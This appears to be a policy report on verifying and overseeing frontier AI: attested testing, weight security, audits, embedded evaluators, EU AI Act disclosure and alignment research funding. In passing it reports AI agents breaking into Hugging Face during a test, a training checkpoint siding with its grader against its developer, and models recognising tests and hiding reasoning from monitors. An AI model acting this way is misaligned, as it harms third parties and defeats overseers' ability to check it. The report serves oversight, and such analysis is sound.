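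The hard part is finding a chip that both sides trust. An enclave protects its user as long as the cloud provider and the chip's manufacturer don't work together against them. Two companies can often accept this assumption, but a government can order companies on its territory to cooperate with it in secret. AMD, Intel and Nvidia, whose technology the pilots used, are all American. China would have to rely on chips from its rival, and the United States would be unlikely to accept an attestation signed by a Chinese manufacturer. Running the test on one chip from each country would make a false score harder to produce, but each state's weights would then be loaded onto a chip made by its rival. The states would probably need a new chip that both could inspect from design to production.

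The state under inspection would also have the chip in its own building. If its engineers extracted the chip's secret numbers, they could sign any attestation they liked. Researchers have broken into earlier enclaves by observing side effects of the computation or by causing faults in it. A company might not face an attacker with the money and patience to do this to a modern chip, but a state inspecting another state would. Inspectors would at least need sealed machines that reveal any tampering.

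Even a perfect attestation describes only the machine that produced it. A state could run honest tests on 10,000 declared chips while it trained a forbidden model on 10,000 others. The other state would need a separate way to count chips, such as sales records, visits to data centres or measurements of power use. A promise to limit training would be even harder to verify, because the attestations would have to cover thousands of chips working together for months. The method looks closer to being useful for checking a narrow promise about one model that both states already know about.

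### Guarding the weights

Denying evaluators access to a model's weights closes one route for stealing them, but a thief can still try the others. Suppose there are five routes into a company's systems, and each has an independent 2% chance of letting a thief in during a year. The chance that at least one does is about 10%. Adding a sixth route for evaluators, guarded as well as the rest, would raise that to about 11%. If the evaluators' route instead had a 10% chance of letting a thief in, the total would be about 19%.

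A company's security therefore depends more on the weakest route in than on the average one, just as security across developers depends most on the worst-guarded company. An evaluator that keeps material from four developers on a badly protected laptop could become the weak point for all four. Double-blind testing helps because the only things worth stealing that the evaluator holds are its own questions and the model's answers.

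A minimum standard for weight security has to specify which attackers it is meant to stop. Measures that stop an amateur may not stop a criminal gang, an employee with a grudge or a foreign intelligence service, and defending against more capable attackers costs more. In its call for information, *Secure AI infrastructure*, the UK government asks companies which attacks worry them most, which protections they can add to existing data centres and which must be built in from the start. The answers affect which companies can meet a strict standard and how soon.

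Outsiders can't easily judge how well each developer guards its weights, because publishing its defences in full would help thieves. An auditor could read the confidential security records, test the defences and publish only a judgement. Brundage and colleagues include information security in an audit's scope for this reason, alongside deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour and social harms such as addiction.

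### Auditing the company as well as the model

Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, now leads AVERI. He and his colleagues want auditors to use confidential information to check developers' claims about safety and security, and to examine the whole company. A model can do harm before it goes on sale, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face during a test.

They propose four levels of assurance. At the first, an auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At the second, the auditor sees more confidential information and examines the company as a whole. At the fourth, the auditor could rule out serious deception by the company. They describe the first level as the best of current practice and recommend it for every frontier developer, with the second as a near-term goal for the leading ones. The third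 and fourth aren't yet feasible. Double-blind tests could help with the higher levels, because an attestation gives the auditor evidence for some claims that would otherwise have to be taken on trust.

An auditor who sees only the finished model can also miss what happened during training. Apollo Research wants outsiders to examine versions saved during training, the training data and the developer's response to warning signs. It argues that a tendency to scheme might appear halfway through training and then disappear from view before the final test. MINT Research reports that Apollo tested saved versions from an OpenAI training run without safety training. In one scenario about breaking a promise, a late version sided with the program that graded it, against its developer's wishes, 87% of the time, compared with 40% for an earlier version. This single scenario shows that such a tendency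 can grow during training, but not that it can then disappear from view, because it was still visible in the late version.

From January 2028, an Illinois law will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent audits each year and publish summaries. If developers can choose and pay the auditor, an auditor that wants repeat business has a reason to be lenient. Brundage has suggested pooled industry funding or a rule that the audited company can pay the auditor but not choose it. AVERI itself refuses cash from frontier developers but accepts computing credits from several.

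### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. He said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman responded on 12 September by pledging the same access at OpenAI.

Anthropic and OpenAI were less generous in negotiations. *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report in The Indian Express, cites two people familiar with the talks who said that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over publication. The companies feared that evaluators would carry secrets to rivals. Anthropic replied that this didn't describe all its discussions and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own conclusions. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential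 information, not approve whole reports.

In mid-October Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR can challenge in public. OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the terms of those agreements at length.

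| Evaluator and developer | What it examines | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | No access to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The part of a risk report on chemical and biological weapons | Needs approval to publish |
| Apollo at OpenAI: six people for four months | Whether models could secretly work against their developer without being caught | Can publish what staff say only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
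| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in the largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than the survey METR had proposed |
| Transluce at OpenAI: six weeks | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Can't publish results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Model internals, to monitor and debug training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

METR's arrangement with Anthropic comes close to what Amodei promised, but OpenAI's agreements, judging by their published terms, don't meet Altman's pledge. According to the post, the evaluators can't read the company's internal chat, can talk only to certain staff and won't check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Its author still welcomes the work because OpenAI allowed it voluntarily. Apollo's terms include a useful safeguard: OpenAI can't remove a finding just because it is unfavourable, and Apollo can tell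 readers how a redaction weakens its conclusions.

Employees also have to feel free to talk to outside evaluators. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, a reprint of a CNBC report, says that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they lost their jobs over how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Either way, colleagues who are unsure what they may tell evaluators will probably share less with them.

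Another limit is the small number of reviewers. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, argues that six people can't audit a frontier laboratory and will spend most of their time just keeping up. The Hugging Face investigation supports his argument, since its three researchers had to leave most of the reading to AI agents.

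An evaluator's independence is in doubt when it has other business with the developer. Anthropic's first named evaluator was Faculty, part of the consultancy Accenture. *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, in Tom's Guide, reports that Anthropic will pay for the work directly and already runs a joint business group with Accenture. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators shouldn't have significant commercial ties of this kind.

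### When secrecy protects and when it hides flaws

Developers defend their redactions by arguing that published details would help rivals and attackers. Security engineers have argued about this since at least 1883, when Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should stay safe even if the enemy knows how it works. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) applies that debate to AI. It grants that secrecy can slow an attacker who must first work out how a system functions. But relying on secrecy is dangerous, because someone else can still find a hidden flaw and nobody outside can help fix it.

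Kerckhoffs's principle lets a cipher's design be public while its key stays secret, and users can change the key if it leaks. Double-blind testing can work the same way. The software that protects both sides should be public, while the evaluator keeps its questions secret and can write new ones. Model weights need secrecy for a different reason. They are valuable in themselves, and a developer can't make a stolen copy harmless by changing its own. The principle is therefore an argument against the unreadable code in the Gemini pilot, but not for publishing a dangerous model's weights.

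Developers also have reason to share a model's architecture with an evaluator such as METR. A design that lets a model do more reasoning without writing it down would be a valuable trade secret, but would make the model's chain of thought less useful for catching misbehaviour. An evaluator could learn about such a design in confidence and publish only its effect on monitoring.

Security researchers who find a specific flaw, such as a prompt that gets around a model's safeguards, usually tell the developer privately and delay publishing so that the developer can fix it first. This works for a closed model, which the developer can update for everyone at once. It works less well for an open-weight model, because people can keep using old copies without the fix. Publishing the prompt might still help people who build defences around such a model.

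Openness also achieves little if nobody examines what has been disclosed. The security expert Bruce Schneier points out that open-source software becomes safer only when people study the code and developers fix the flaws found. Many who benefit from this work have little reason to do it themselves, which is the free-rider problem again. A government that forces developers to open their records to outsiders may therefore also have to pay someone to read them.

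## What developers must disclose: the EU rules and a transparency index

The European Union's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose AI models in Europe to document how they built and tested them. Companies with the most capable models must also test them, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine companies that don't comply. A voluntary Code of Practice explains these duties in more detail and adds a commitment to use outside evaluators. Most of the documents go to the Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models, and the public mostly gets summaries.

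By one measure, companies have also become less open with the public. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gave 13 developers an average score of about 41 out of 100, down from 58 the year before.

### Who receives what

The European Commission's *Article 53* reproduces the law's text on the duties of every developer of a general-purpose model. A developer must keep technical documentation, tell companies that build on the model what it can and can't do, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* gives the start of the list of additional duties for models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk that comes with the most advanced capabilities and could spread widely.

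The law states these duties in a few lines. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which independent experts drafted, has a long chapter on how a developer can meet the stricter duties. Signing the Code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign has to show the Commission that it complies in some other way. The signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026).

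The table shows who receives each document when a developer follows the Code.

| Document | Which developers | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | All, with an exemption for some open-source models | The AI Office and national authorities, if they ask |
| Guide to the model's abilities and limits | All, with the same exemption | Companies that build the model into their products |
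| Summary of training content | All | The public |
| Safety and security framework | Those with systemic-risk models | The AI Office in full; the public in summary, in some cases |
| Model report | Those with systemic-risk models | The AI Office in full; the public in summary, in some cases |
| Outside evaluators' reports | Those with systemic-risk models | The AI Office, with the model report |
| Serious incident reports | Those with systemic-risk models | The AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities |

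The Act presumes systemic risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. In a statement printed in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs who led the drafting of the safety chapter said they had written it for about 5 to 15 companies. They warned that hundreds of models might pass the threshold within a few years.

A safety and security framework is a developer's general plan. It defines levels of dangerous capability, the protections each level requires, and how the developer decides whether a risk is acceptable. A model report applies the plan to one model. In it, the developer describes how it trained the model, gives the results of its safety tests, and argues that the remaining risk is acceptable. The developer must also name the conditions under which that argument would fail, and update the report if one occurs.

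The AI Office gets both documents unredacted, except where national security law requires redactions in a model report. The developer has to publish a summary only if assessing or reducing a systemic risk requires it, and can remove details that would weaken its protections or reveal sensitive business information. The full model report is therefore a club good, available to the developer and the AI Office. If a test is missing from the summary, a researcher can't tell whether the developer never ran it or left out the result.

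The AI Office also learns how a developer protects its model weights. At a minimum, the developer must plan for disloyal insiders and for a group comparable to ten experienced attackers who start with no access to the company and spend several months and up to €1 million. It must also plan for any other attackers it expects, but under the Code the developer decides whether those include a foreign intelligence service. A model is exempt if anyone can already download a more capable one, presumably because a thief would gain little.

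Deadlines for incident reports depend on the harm. A developer has two days from learning that its model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cyberattack or the theft of weights, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. An attack like the one OpenAI's agents made on Hugging Face seems to fall under the five-day limit. The developer must submit a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The Code doesn't require anyone to publish these reports.

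### Descriptions of tests, not explanations

None of these duties requires a developer to explain how its model produces an answer. A model report must describe each relevant test, how the developer ran and scored it, and its results. The developer must also justify its decision to release the model, but it can do so from test results alone.

The report also includes at least five random examples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test. Five examples can show what a test looks like, but they will probably miss a rare fault. If a model misbehaves in 1% of runs, five random examples have about a 5% chance of including one of those runs. The AI Office can ask for more, and 300 would raise the chance to about 95%.

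A developer comes closest to having to explain its model after a serious incident. The final report must include a root cause analysis covering the outputs that led to the harm and the factors that contributed to them, including the inputs and any failed safeguards. A developer could probably satisfy this by showing that a user typed a certain prompt and a filter missed it, without finding out what in the model produced the harmful answer.

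The Code requires every signatory with a systemic-risk model to examine four dangers: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over the model, large cyberattacks and mass manipulation. Signatories must also look for other risks, and discrimination is one example they must consider. But a developer whose chatbot gave worse medical advice in one dialect would have to analyse the problem in depth only if it judged the risk to be systemic. Otherwise, its model report might not mention the problem.

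The Code lists a lack of explainability as a possible source of risk, but it does not require developers to reduce that risk through interpretability research. This may be sensible for now, because the inventors of attribution graphs got satisfying insight from them for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. If developers had to explain every harmful answer, many of the explanations would be unreliable. The Code does require tests to match the state of the art, so the AI Office could expect more as the methods improve.

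Evaluators have a stronger claim to look inside a model. Under the Code, developers must give evaluation teams, including independent outside ones, adequate access. This can include activations, chains of thought and versions of the model with few safeguards. The Code suggests at least 20 working days for most evaluations, while Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week for Claude Sonnet 4.5. But developers have to provide access to activations only "as appropriate", and they may go without outside evaluators if they searched early and couldn't appoint qualified ones.

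How a developer reads "as appropriate" matters because the Code also requires it to minimise the risk that a model deceives its testers. Apollo Research (2026) warns that models could undermine the assessments the Act depends on if they recognise when they are being tested. Researchers needed access to Sonnet 4.5's activations to measure that effect in the model.

The Code is more specific about readable reasoning. After releasing a model, a developer must normally give a number of outside evaluators free access to it, including its chain of thought if it has one. The developer usually can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 working days. A model report should also mention, for example, that the chain of thought has become harder for people to read. OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor is close to this example. However, the developer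 only has to report such a decline. The Code sets no minimum level of readability, although the theory of weakest-link goods would recommend one.

### What the Commission can demand

Until August 2026, the Commission depended on companies' goodwill for access to their models. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that in May, OpenAI offered the Commission access to a new model, GPT-5.5 Cyber, while Anthropic had not given it access to Mythos after four or five meetings about the model. The UK AI Security Institute had already tested Mythos, although it has no regulation to enforce.

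The Commission can now request documents, evaluate models, order developers to reduce risks, and impose fines. In extreme cases, it can have a model withdrawn from the market. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could pay up to €600 million. ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models* lists the grounds for a fine, which include giving misleading information and refusing access to a model.

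An official evaluation could involve more access than most outside evaluators have had. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the Commission can request the weights, the source code and permission to inspect and change the system's state while the model runs. Its access can match that of any employee. It can also require the company to turn off logging of the evaluators' activity, which gives their questions legal protection similar to what a double-blind test provides through hardware. METR's agreement with Anthropic excludes the model's architecture, but the AI Office can ask any signatory with a systemic-risk model for a detailed description of that model's architecture.

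According to the European Commission's *Article 92*, the AI Office can evaluate a model only to investigate a systemic risk, or to judge compliance when the developer's documents aren't enough. The Commission may appoint independent experts, but it must consider any contracts they have had with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months. This protects their independence but could rule out some of the most experienced people, since experience with frontier models usually comes from working with the companies that make them.

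The AI Office may not have enough staff for many such evaluations. The Code's chairs wanted the office's AI safety unit to grow to 100 people. In a report cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the think tank Pour Demain judged the office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

### The first requests

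In March 2026, an AI Office official complained that larger companies were hesitant to share information, including the summary of training content that the law already required (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*). At the time, the office could do little except keep talking to them.

In late August, the Commission sent its first formal requests for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets. One asked developers about model security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a detailed summary of their training content nor joined informal talks about compliance. The Commission at first named no recipients, but cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* identifies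 OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients. Both had admitted that their models attacked other companies during tests.

The Commission also wants to rely less on what companies tell it. It is building its own secure test environments and has discussed them with both companies, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). In October it was still reviewing the replies to its requests. A request doesn't mean that a company has broken the law, as Arab 48 points out. Developers have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

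### State laws and a voluntary accord in the United States

The United States has no comparable federal law, but some states have passed their own. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, and a report when they release a new frontier model. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office, normally within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties with a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. Illinois' SB 315 adds yearly independent audits, starting in 2028.

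Anyone in any country can read the framework that a company publishes under California's law, apart from redactions, while under the EU's Code companies give the full version to the AI Office. But California's officials can't demand a model's weights and test the model themselves. The Illinois audits could partly make up for this, because the auditor can compare what a company publishes with what it does.

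In September 2026, President Trump and six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. It is voluntary, so a company that ignored it would risk only its reputation.

### Scoring what companies publish

Participation in the Foundation Model Transparency Index is voluntary, and anyone can use its results for free. Its indicators cover what goes into a model (such as data and computing), the model itself, and its use after release. Each indicator has a definition, notes on what would satisfy it, and an example of an adequate disclosure. The researchers gather what a company has made public, give the company a point for each indicator it satisfies, and let it clarify or add to its disclosures.

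The index's criteria include disclosure of the amount of computation used in training. In 2024, AI21 Labs reported 6 × 10²³ operations. That is about one seventeenth of the EU's threshold, so the Act wouldn't presume that the model has systemic risk. Readers couldn't have made this comparison if the company had written only that training took "substantial computing resources". In 2025, AI21 Labs no longer gave the figure.

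The same company had estimated the carbon emissions from training at between 2 and 300 tonnes. Wan and colleagues count this as a disclosure too, although the top of the range is 150 times the bottom. A high score therefore shows that a company has released a lot of information, but some of it may be vague or wrong.

IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The average rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 41. Companies disclosed least about their training data, training computation, how people use their models, and the effects of that use.

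Some of the fall comes from changes in the index. The researchers replaced many indicators and added companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. In 2024 every company submitted its own report, but this time the researchers had to collect the information on six companies themselves, including Mistral, which lost 37 points. Companies that submit their own reports tend to score considerably higher. But the added companies don't explain why Meta lost 29 points and OpenAI 14, and some companies, such as AI21 Labs, stopped publishing information they had published before.

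Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all scored in the middle of the ranking. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid the bottom but have little reason to aim for the top. Public goods theory would predict this. The most open companies sell mainly to other businesses, which may demand this kind of information before they buy.

### Does disclosure make models safer?

Published information can make a model safer only if it is accurate, somebody notices a problem in it and the developer then has to respond. The index measures none of these conditions, so IBM's score doesn't show that its models are safer than Anthropic's. A company could raise its score by ten points without changing its model.

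Disclosures can also be selective. When outside evaluators test an OpenAI model, the company publishes excerpts from their reports in its system card and has the final say on the content, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). A system card could therefore be accurate but still omit the most worrying result. The Code partly addresses this by requiring developers to send the AI Office any available reports by the evaluators themselves, subject to existing confidentiality agreements. Officials could then compare the two versions, although the public normally couldn't.

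Defenders of disclosure can reply that even selective reports reveal gaps once people can compare them. In the index, for example, none of the 13 companies adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it reports results on. Because all of them fell short, a buyer or regulator has reason to discount published test scores across the industry, and evaluators have another reason to keep their test questions secret.

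The missing training summaries are a second example. The law requires every developer to publish a summary, so anyone could see which companies hadn't, and the AI Office wrote to more than 30 of them. Disclosure led to enforcement in this case, but it hasn't yet led to a safer model. The summaries mainly help copyright holders.

Anthropic's disclosures that it had accidentally trained against chains of thought are more closely linked to safety, and no law required them. They gave Redwood Research grounds to criticise the company's process. But under a voluntary system, another company that makes this mistake can stay silent and avoid criticism.

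The AI Office is best placed to make such comparisons because it receives full reports from most of the leading developers. It has to protect their trade secrets, but it could probably publish totals without naming anyone, such as how many developers gave evaluators access to activations or tested whether a model was hiding its abilities. Outsiders would then know which checks the industry tends to skip, and companies would have less to fear from rivals than if they had to publish their full reports.

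## Paying for the research together: the Alignment Project

Disclosure rules make developers share what they already know about their models, but new findings require research. Each government, company or foundation that might fund that research can wait for another to pay. The Alignment Project tries to get them to fund it together. The UK AI Security Institute leads the project, with money from public bodies in three countries and from several AI companies, foundations and investors.

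Alignment research aims to make AI systems do what people intend without harmful side effects. The fund invited proposals on interpretability as one way to do this, and it also accepts work on software and hardware security relevant to risks from AI.

### From £15 million to £27 million

In July 2025, the UK government announced a fund of over £15 million in *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The first partners included the Canadian AI Safety Institute, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services (AWS), the philanthropic funder Schmidt Sciences and two British public research funders. AWS offered up to £5 million in cloud computing credits. At $3 an hour for an H100 chip, the full amount would buy more than 2 million hours, enough to train over 500 cross-layer transcoders for a model the size of the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2. But researchers can spend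 the credits only with Amazon, and honouring them probably costs Amazon less than their face value.

On 20 February 2026, the project's total funding rose to £27 million. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, and Microsoft, the Australian government's AI safety institute and several private funders also joined. The UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* gives a separate figure only for OpenAI, so readers can't work out how much British taxpayers paid.

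The institute's parent department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), expected a second round that summer, according to its *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The round didn't open on schedule. By August, the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* described the fund as closed to applications and unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, although the institute planned other academic grants. A team whose project goes well therefore can't count on the same fund to pay for the next stage.

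### Choosing 60 projects from 800 applications

The Alignment Project received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, from the UK AI Security Institute, sets out five tests: whether a proposal is relevant, feasible, innovative and likely to produce something people can use, and whether the team can deliver it. The institute shortlisted 101 proposals and assigned each a "research sponsor", an expert who spent about four weeks helping the applicants improve their plan. A panel that did not include the sponsors then assessed the full applications.

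Sixty projects received funding, about one in 13 of those that applied. The £27 million works out to an average of £450,000 per project. At that average, funding the other 41 shortlisted proposals would have cost about £18 million more. Some of those proposals presumably did not merit funding, so this is an upper estimate of the first round's funding shortfall.

The winners came from only eight countries, although researchers anywhere could apply, including a researcher in Nairobi who can't use NDIF without an American collaborator. The fund normally pays monthly in arrears, which is easier for a university with cash reserves than for a small group without them. It also looks for a record of successful research, which is harder to build where research has had little funding.

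### What some of the projects do

LawZero, a nonprofit that Yoshua Bengio founded, is developing a system called Scientist AI. One part of the system proposes hypotheses and another checks them, and the two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. The system also tracks where its information came from and how much to trust it. This design could make a model easier to monitor. But if training rewards the first part for getting its hypotheses past the second, that part may learn to write persuasive text instead of honest text.

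Bengio also sits on the expert board that advises the fund on its direction. The institute says it considers conflicts of interest during selection. It could make this easier to check by publishing which advisers recused themselves from which decisions.

The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT lead a project on rules and incentives for AI systems. Part of it concerns memory, because a developer can build a system that deliberately forgets. An AI auditor could, for example, read a company's confidential records, report one agreed conclusion and then forget everything else, which a human auditor can't promise to do. Such a system might ease developers' fear that outside evaluators will carry secrets to rivals, if both sides could verify that the system had forgotten.

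Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are working on the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a model's weights during training. Suppose training could end in either of two models that score equally well, one that does its task honestly and one that has learned to please the grader. With today's optimisers, a developer can't easily predict which one training will produce. The results of their method, Energy Conserving Descent, should follow a known probability distribution, so a developer might be able to estimate the odds and shift them towards the honest model.

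They will also test whether a change to the attention layers makes training faster and improves performance, which any developer would want regardless of its views on safety. The project is an example of safety research that may be hard to separate from capabilities research, and it shows why a company might gain commercially from a safety fund.

Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees* describes two more projects. One will build a mathematical model of how training can produce a dangerously misaligned system, and the other will study what data AI agents need to reflect people's honest preferences. None of these five projects analyses the inner workings of a finished model the way an attribution graph does. Scientist AI comes closest to transparency, and the optimiser project tries to explain how training arrives at one model instead of another.

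It is too early to judge the fund by its results. The institute recommended that projects last 6 to 24 months, so some that began around the February announcement could run until early 2028.

### Who may publish, and who may use the results

The fund doesn't guarantee that its results will become public goods. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), researchers own what they produce, but the Alignment Project gets a free, permanent, worldwide licence to use it and can pass that licence on to others. Whether researchers can publish depends on the type of project and on which partner funds it. The institute advised researchers to check with their funder before releasing anything.

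Universities and nonprofits typically get grants, while companies may get venture capital in exchange for shares. An investor who wants a start-up to sell its monitoring tool has little reason to let the company give it away. The coalition could also license an unpublished result to its own backers, including the AI companies, making it a club good available only to those who paid. When an applicant asked how the fund would make its results accessible to the public, the institute pointed to its test of usefulness but named no specific measures.

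DSIT's sample agreement for grants that come directly from the British government defines confidential information broadly enough to include anything the parties develop in the funded work. The definition alone doesn't forbid publication, but it gives researchers good reason to get written permission. Either side can end the grant on 30 working days' notice, so the government could end a project that isn't making progress, but also one whose findings embarrass it. The funders could protect researchers by making publication the default, with a short list of exceptions for results that would help attackers.

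### What pooling solves

Pooling lets each funder pay part of the cost and gain from all of the research. But a funder that stays out also gains, like the states that hoped to benefit without paying, so pooling changes whether a funder joins only if the others would withdraw without it.

OpenAI joined nearly seven months after the launch, when other partners had already committed £15 million. Unless its decision brought in other funders, OpenAI added only its own £5.6 million to the £27 million total for research.

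The pool saves the funders work even without conditional promises. A small foundation would struggle to assess 800 proposals in subjects from cryptography to cognitive science, and five foundations doing so separately would repeat most of the effort. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* cites the institute's existing selection process and its large set of reviewed proposals as reasons for contributing. The pool also lets researchers reach many funders with one application.

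Those who don't contribute to the fund can use what its researchers publish, and contributors can't make them share the cost. The UK AI Security Institute doesn't list the US government, Google, Meta or xAI among the fund's backers. Not all of them are free riders in general, since Google paid for Gemma Scope and the US government paid for NDIF.

### Companies that pay for research on their own products

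OpenAI argues that companies should study problems that need frontier models and a lot of computing power, while independent researchers are better placed to explore ideas that don't fit any company's plans. Such ideas would matter most if the industry's current methods failed on more capable systems. This is a good reason to fund outsiders, and also a reason not to let the companies choose who gets the money.

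OpenAI says its contribution doesn't influence the selection process. This is plausible for the first round, because experts had already reviewed the proposals it helped fund. But the fund's rules let each partner score applications by its own criteria, so another company, or OpenAI in a later round, could take a more active part in selection.

A company can also influence research by shaping which questions a fund supports. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* sets two goals: preventing AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even if they try to, and designing systems that don't try. Developers need research on both. A project on whether a developer's safety claims are true fits these goals less well, although the fund accepts non-technical proposals. The advisers who guide the fund's focus include Zico Kolter, who, as Transformer's *UK launches £15 million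 AI alignment project* notes, was on OpenAI's board when the fund launched. They also include academics and the head of Redwood Research, which has publicly criticised Anthropic's training process.

Pooling the money makes researchers less dependent on any one company. OpenAI supplied about a fifth of it, enough for about 12 average-sized projects. Losing that share would hurt the fund, so it has some reason to keep OpenAI happy. But a researcher who criticises OpenAI has much less to fear than one whose whole salary comes from the company.

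Funds that rely more on industry offer less of this protection. *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, lists 11 recipients of more than $5 million. One is Apollo Research, which is building monitors to catch AI agents that scheme against their developers. Apollo also evaluates models from some of the association's members. The monitors may be excellent, but an evaluator that depends on the industry for both grants and access to models has more to lose from a harsh finding.

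A stricter arrangement would take money from companies over several years, give them no vote on individual grants and publish how much each one paid. Governments could also make the payments compulsory, much like the pooled industry funding Brundage has suggested for audits. Companies that don't contribute now would then have to.

### How much is £27 million?

At the exchange rate OpenAI used, £27 million is about $36 million. Few funds report their interpretability spending separately, so the table compares whole programmes, several of which also cover other safety research. The figure for 2022 comes from Good Ventures' *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems*. Recipients of that funding for interpretability included Ganguli and David Bau, whose laboratory later built NDIF. The figures for the smaller grants come from Open Philanthropy's *Practical AI Alignment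 and Interpretability Research Group* and Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026).

| Programme | Who pays | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project, first round | Governments, companies and private funders | About $36 million |
| Alignment grants, 2022 | A philanthropic foundation | $16.6 million |
| NDIF, 2024–2028 | US National Science Foundation | $9 million, with the computers funded separately |
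| AI Safety Fund, one set of grants | Frontier Model Forum's fund | More than $5 million |
| One interpretability group, for two years | A philanthropic funder | $737,000 |
| Research on open-weight models | An AI company | Up to $50,000 in credits per project |

The Alignment Project is large by these standards, and much larger than the institute's own Challenge Fund, which offers £50,000 to £200,000 per project, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Grants*. But the Alignment Project is modest compared with the cost of employing staff who can test frontier models. The institute has recruited more than 100 technical staff. If each cost £150,000 a year, including overheads, 100 of them would cost £15 million a year, as much as the Alignment Project's fund at its launch.

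NSF and Nvidia have put $152 million into the Allen Institute's project to build open AI models, about four times the Alignment Project's total. The gap with a frontier developer's budget would be larger.

The average grant is £450,000 (about $600,000). OpenAI gave METR computing credits worth about two thirds as much for the six-day Hugging Face investigation. An award of this size suits mathematical work or experiments on small models. It would cover little of the work if a team had to study thousands of long transcripts from the most capable models.

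### A CERN for AI

A grant of up to two years also can't sustain a laboratory. The Alignment Project won't pay for equipment whose main use comes after a project ends, and it expects teams to already have the skills they need. Some researchers and policymakers therefore want a more permanent institution, modelled on CERN.

Proposals for a CERN-like AI research organisation differ on what it would do. RAND's *Assessing the Value of a CERN-Like Multinational Research Organization for AI* (2025) sorts the overlapping proposals into five concepts and suggests comparing them with Porter's five forces, a business strategy tool for examining how much pressure an organisation faces from existing competitors, new entrants, substitutes, suppliers and customers.

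A joint interpretability laboratory would probably have the most trouble with its suppliers. It would need chips, specialists and the weights of frontier models, and a handful of companies control most of these and compete with it for staff. If they withheld their weights, the laboratory could study only open-weight models, and NDIF already offers a far cheaper way to do that. Governments and auditors would be the natural customers, but they couldn't apply the laboratory's methods to a closed model without the developer's permission.

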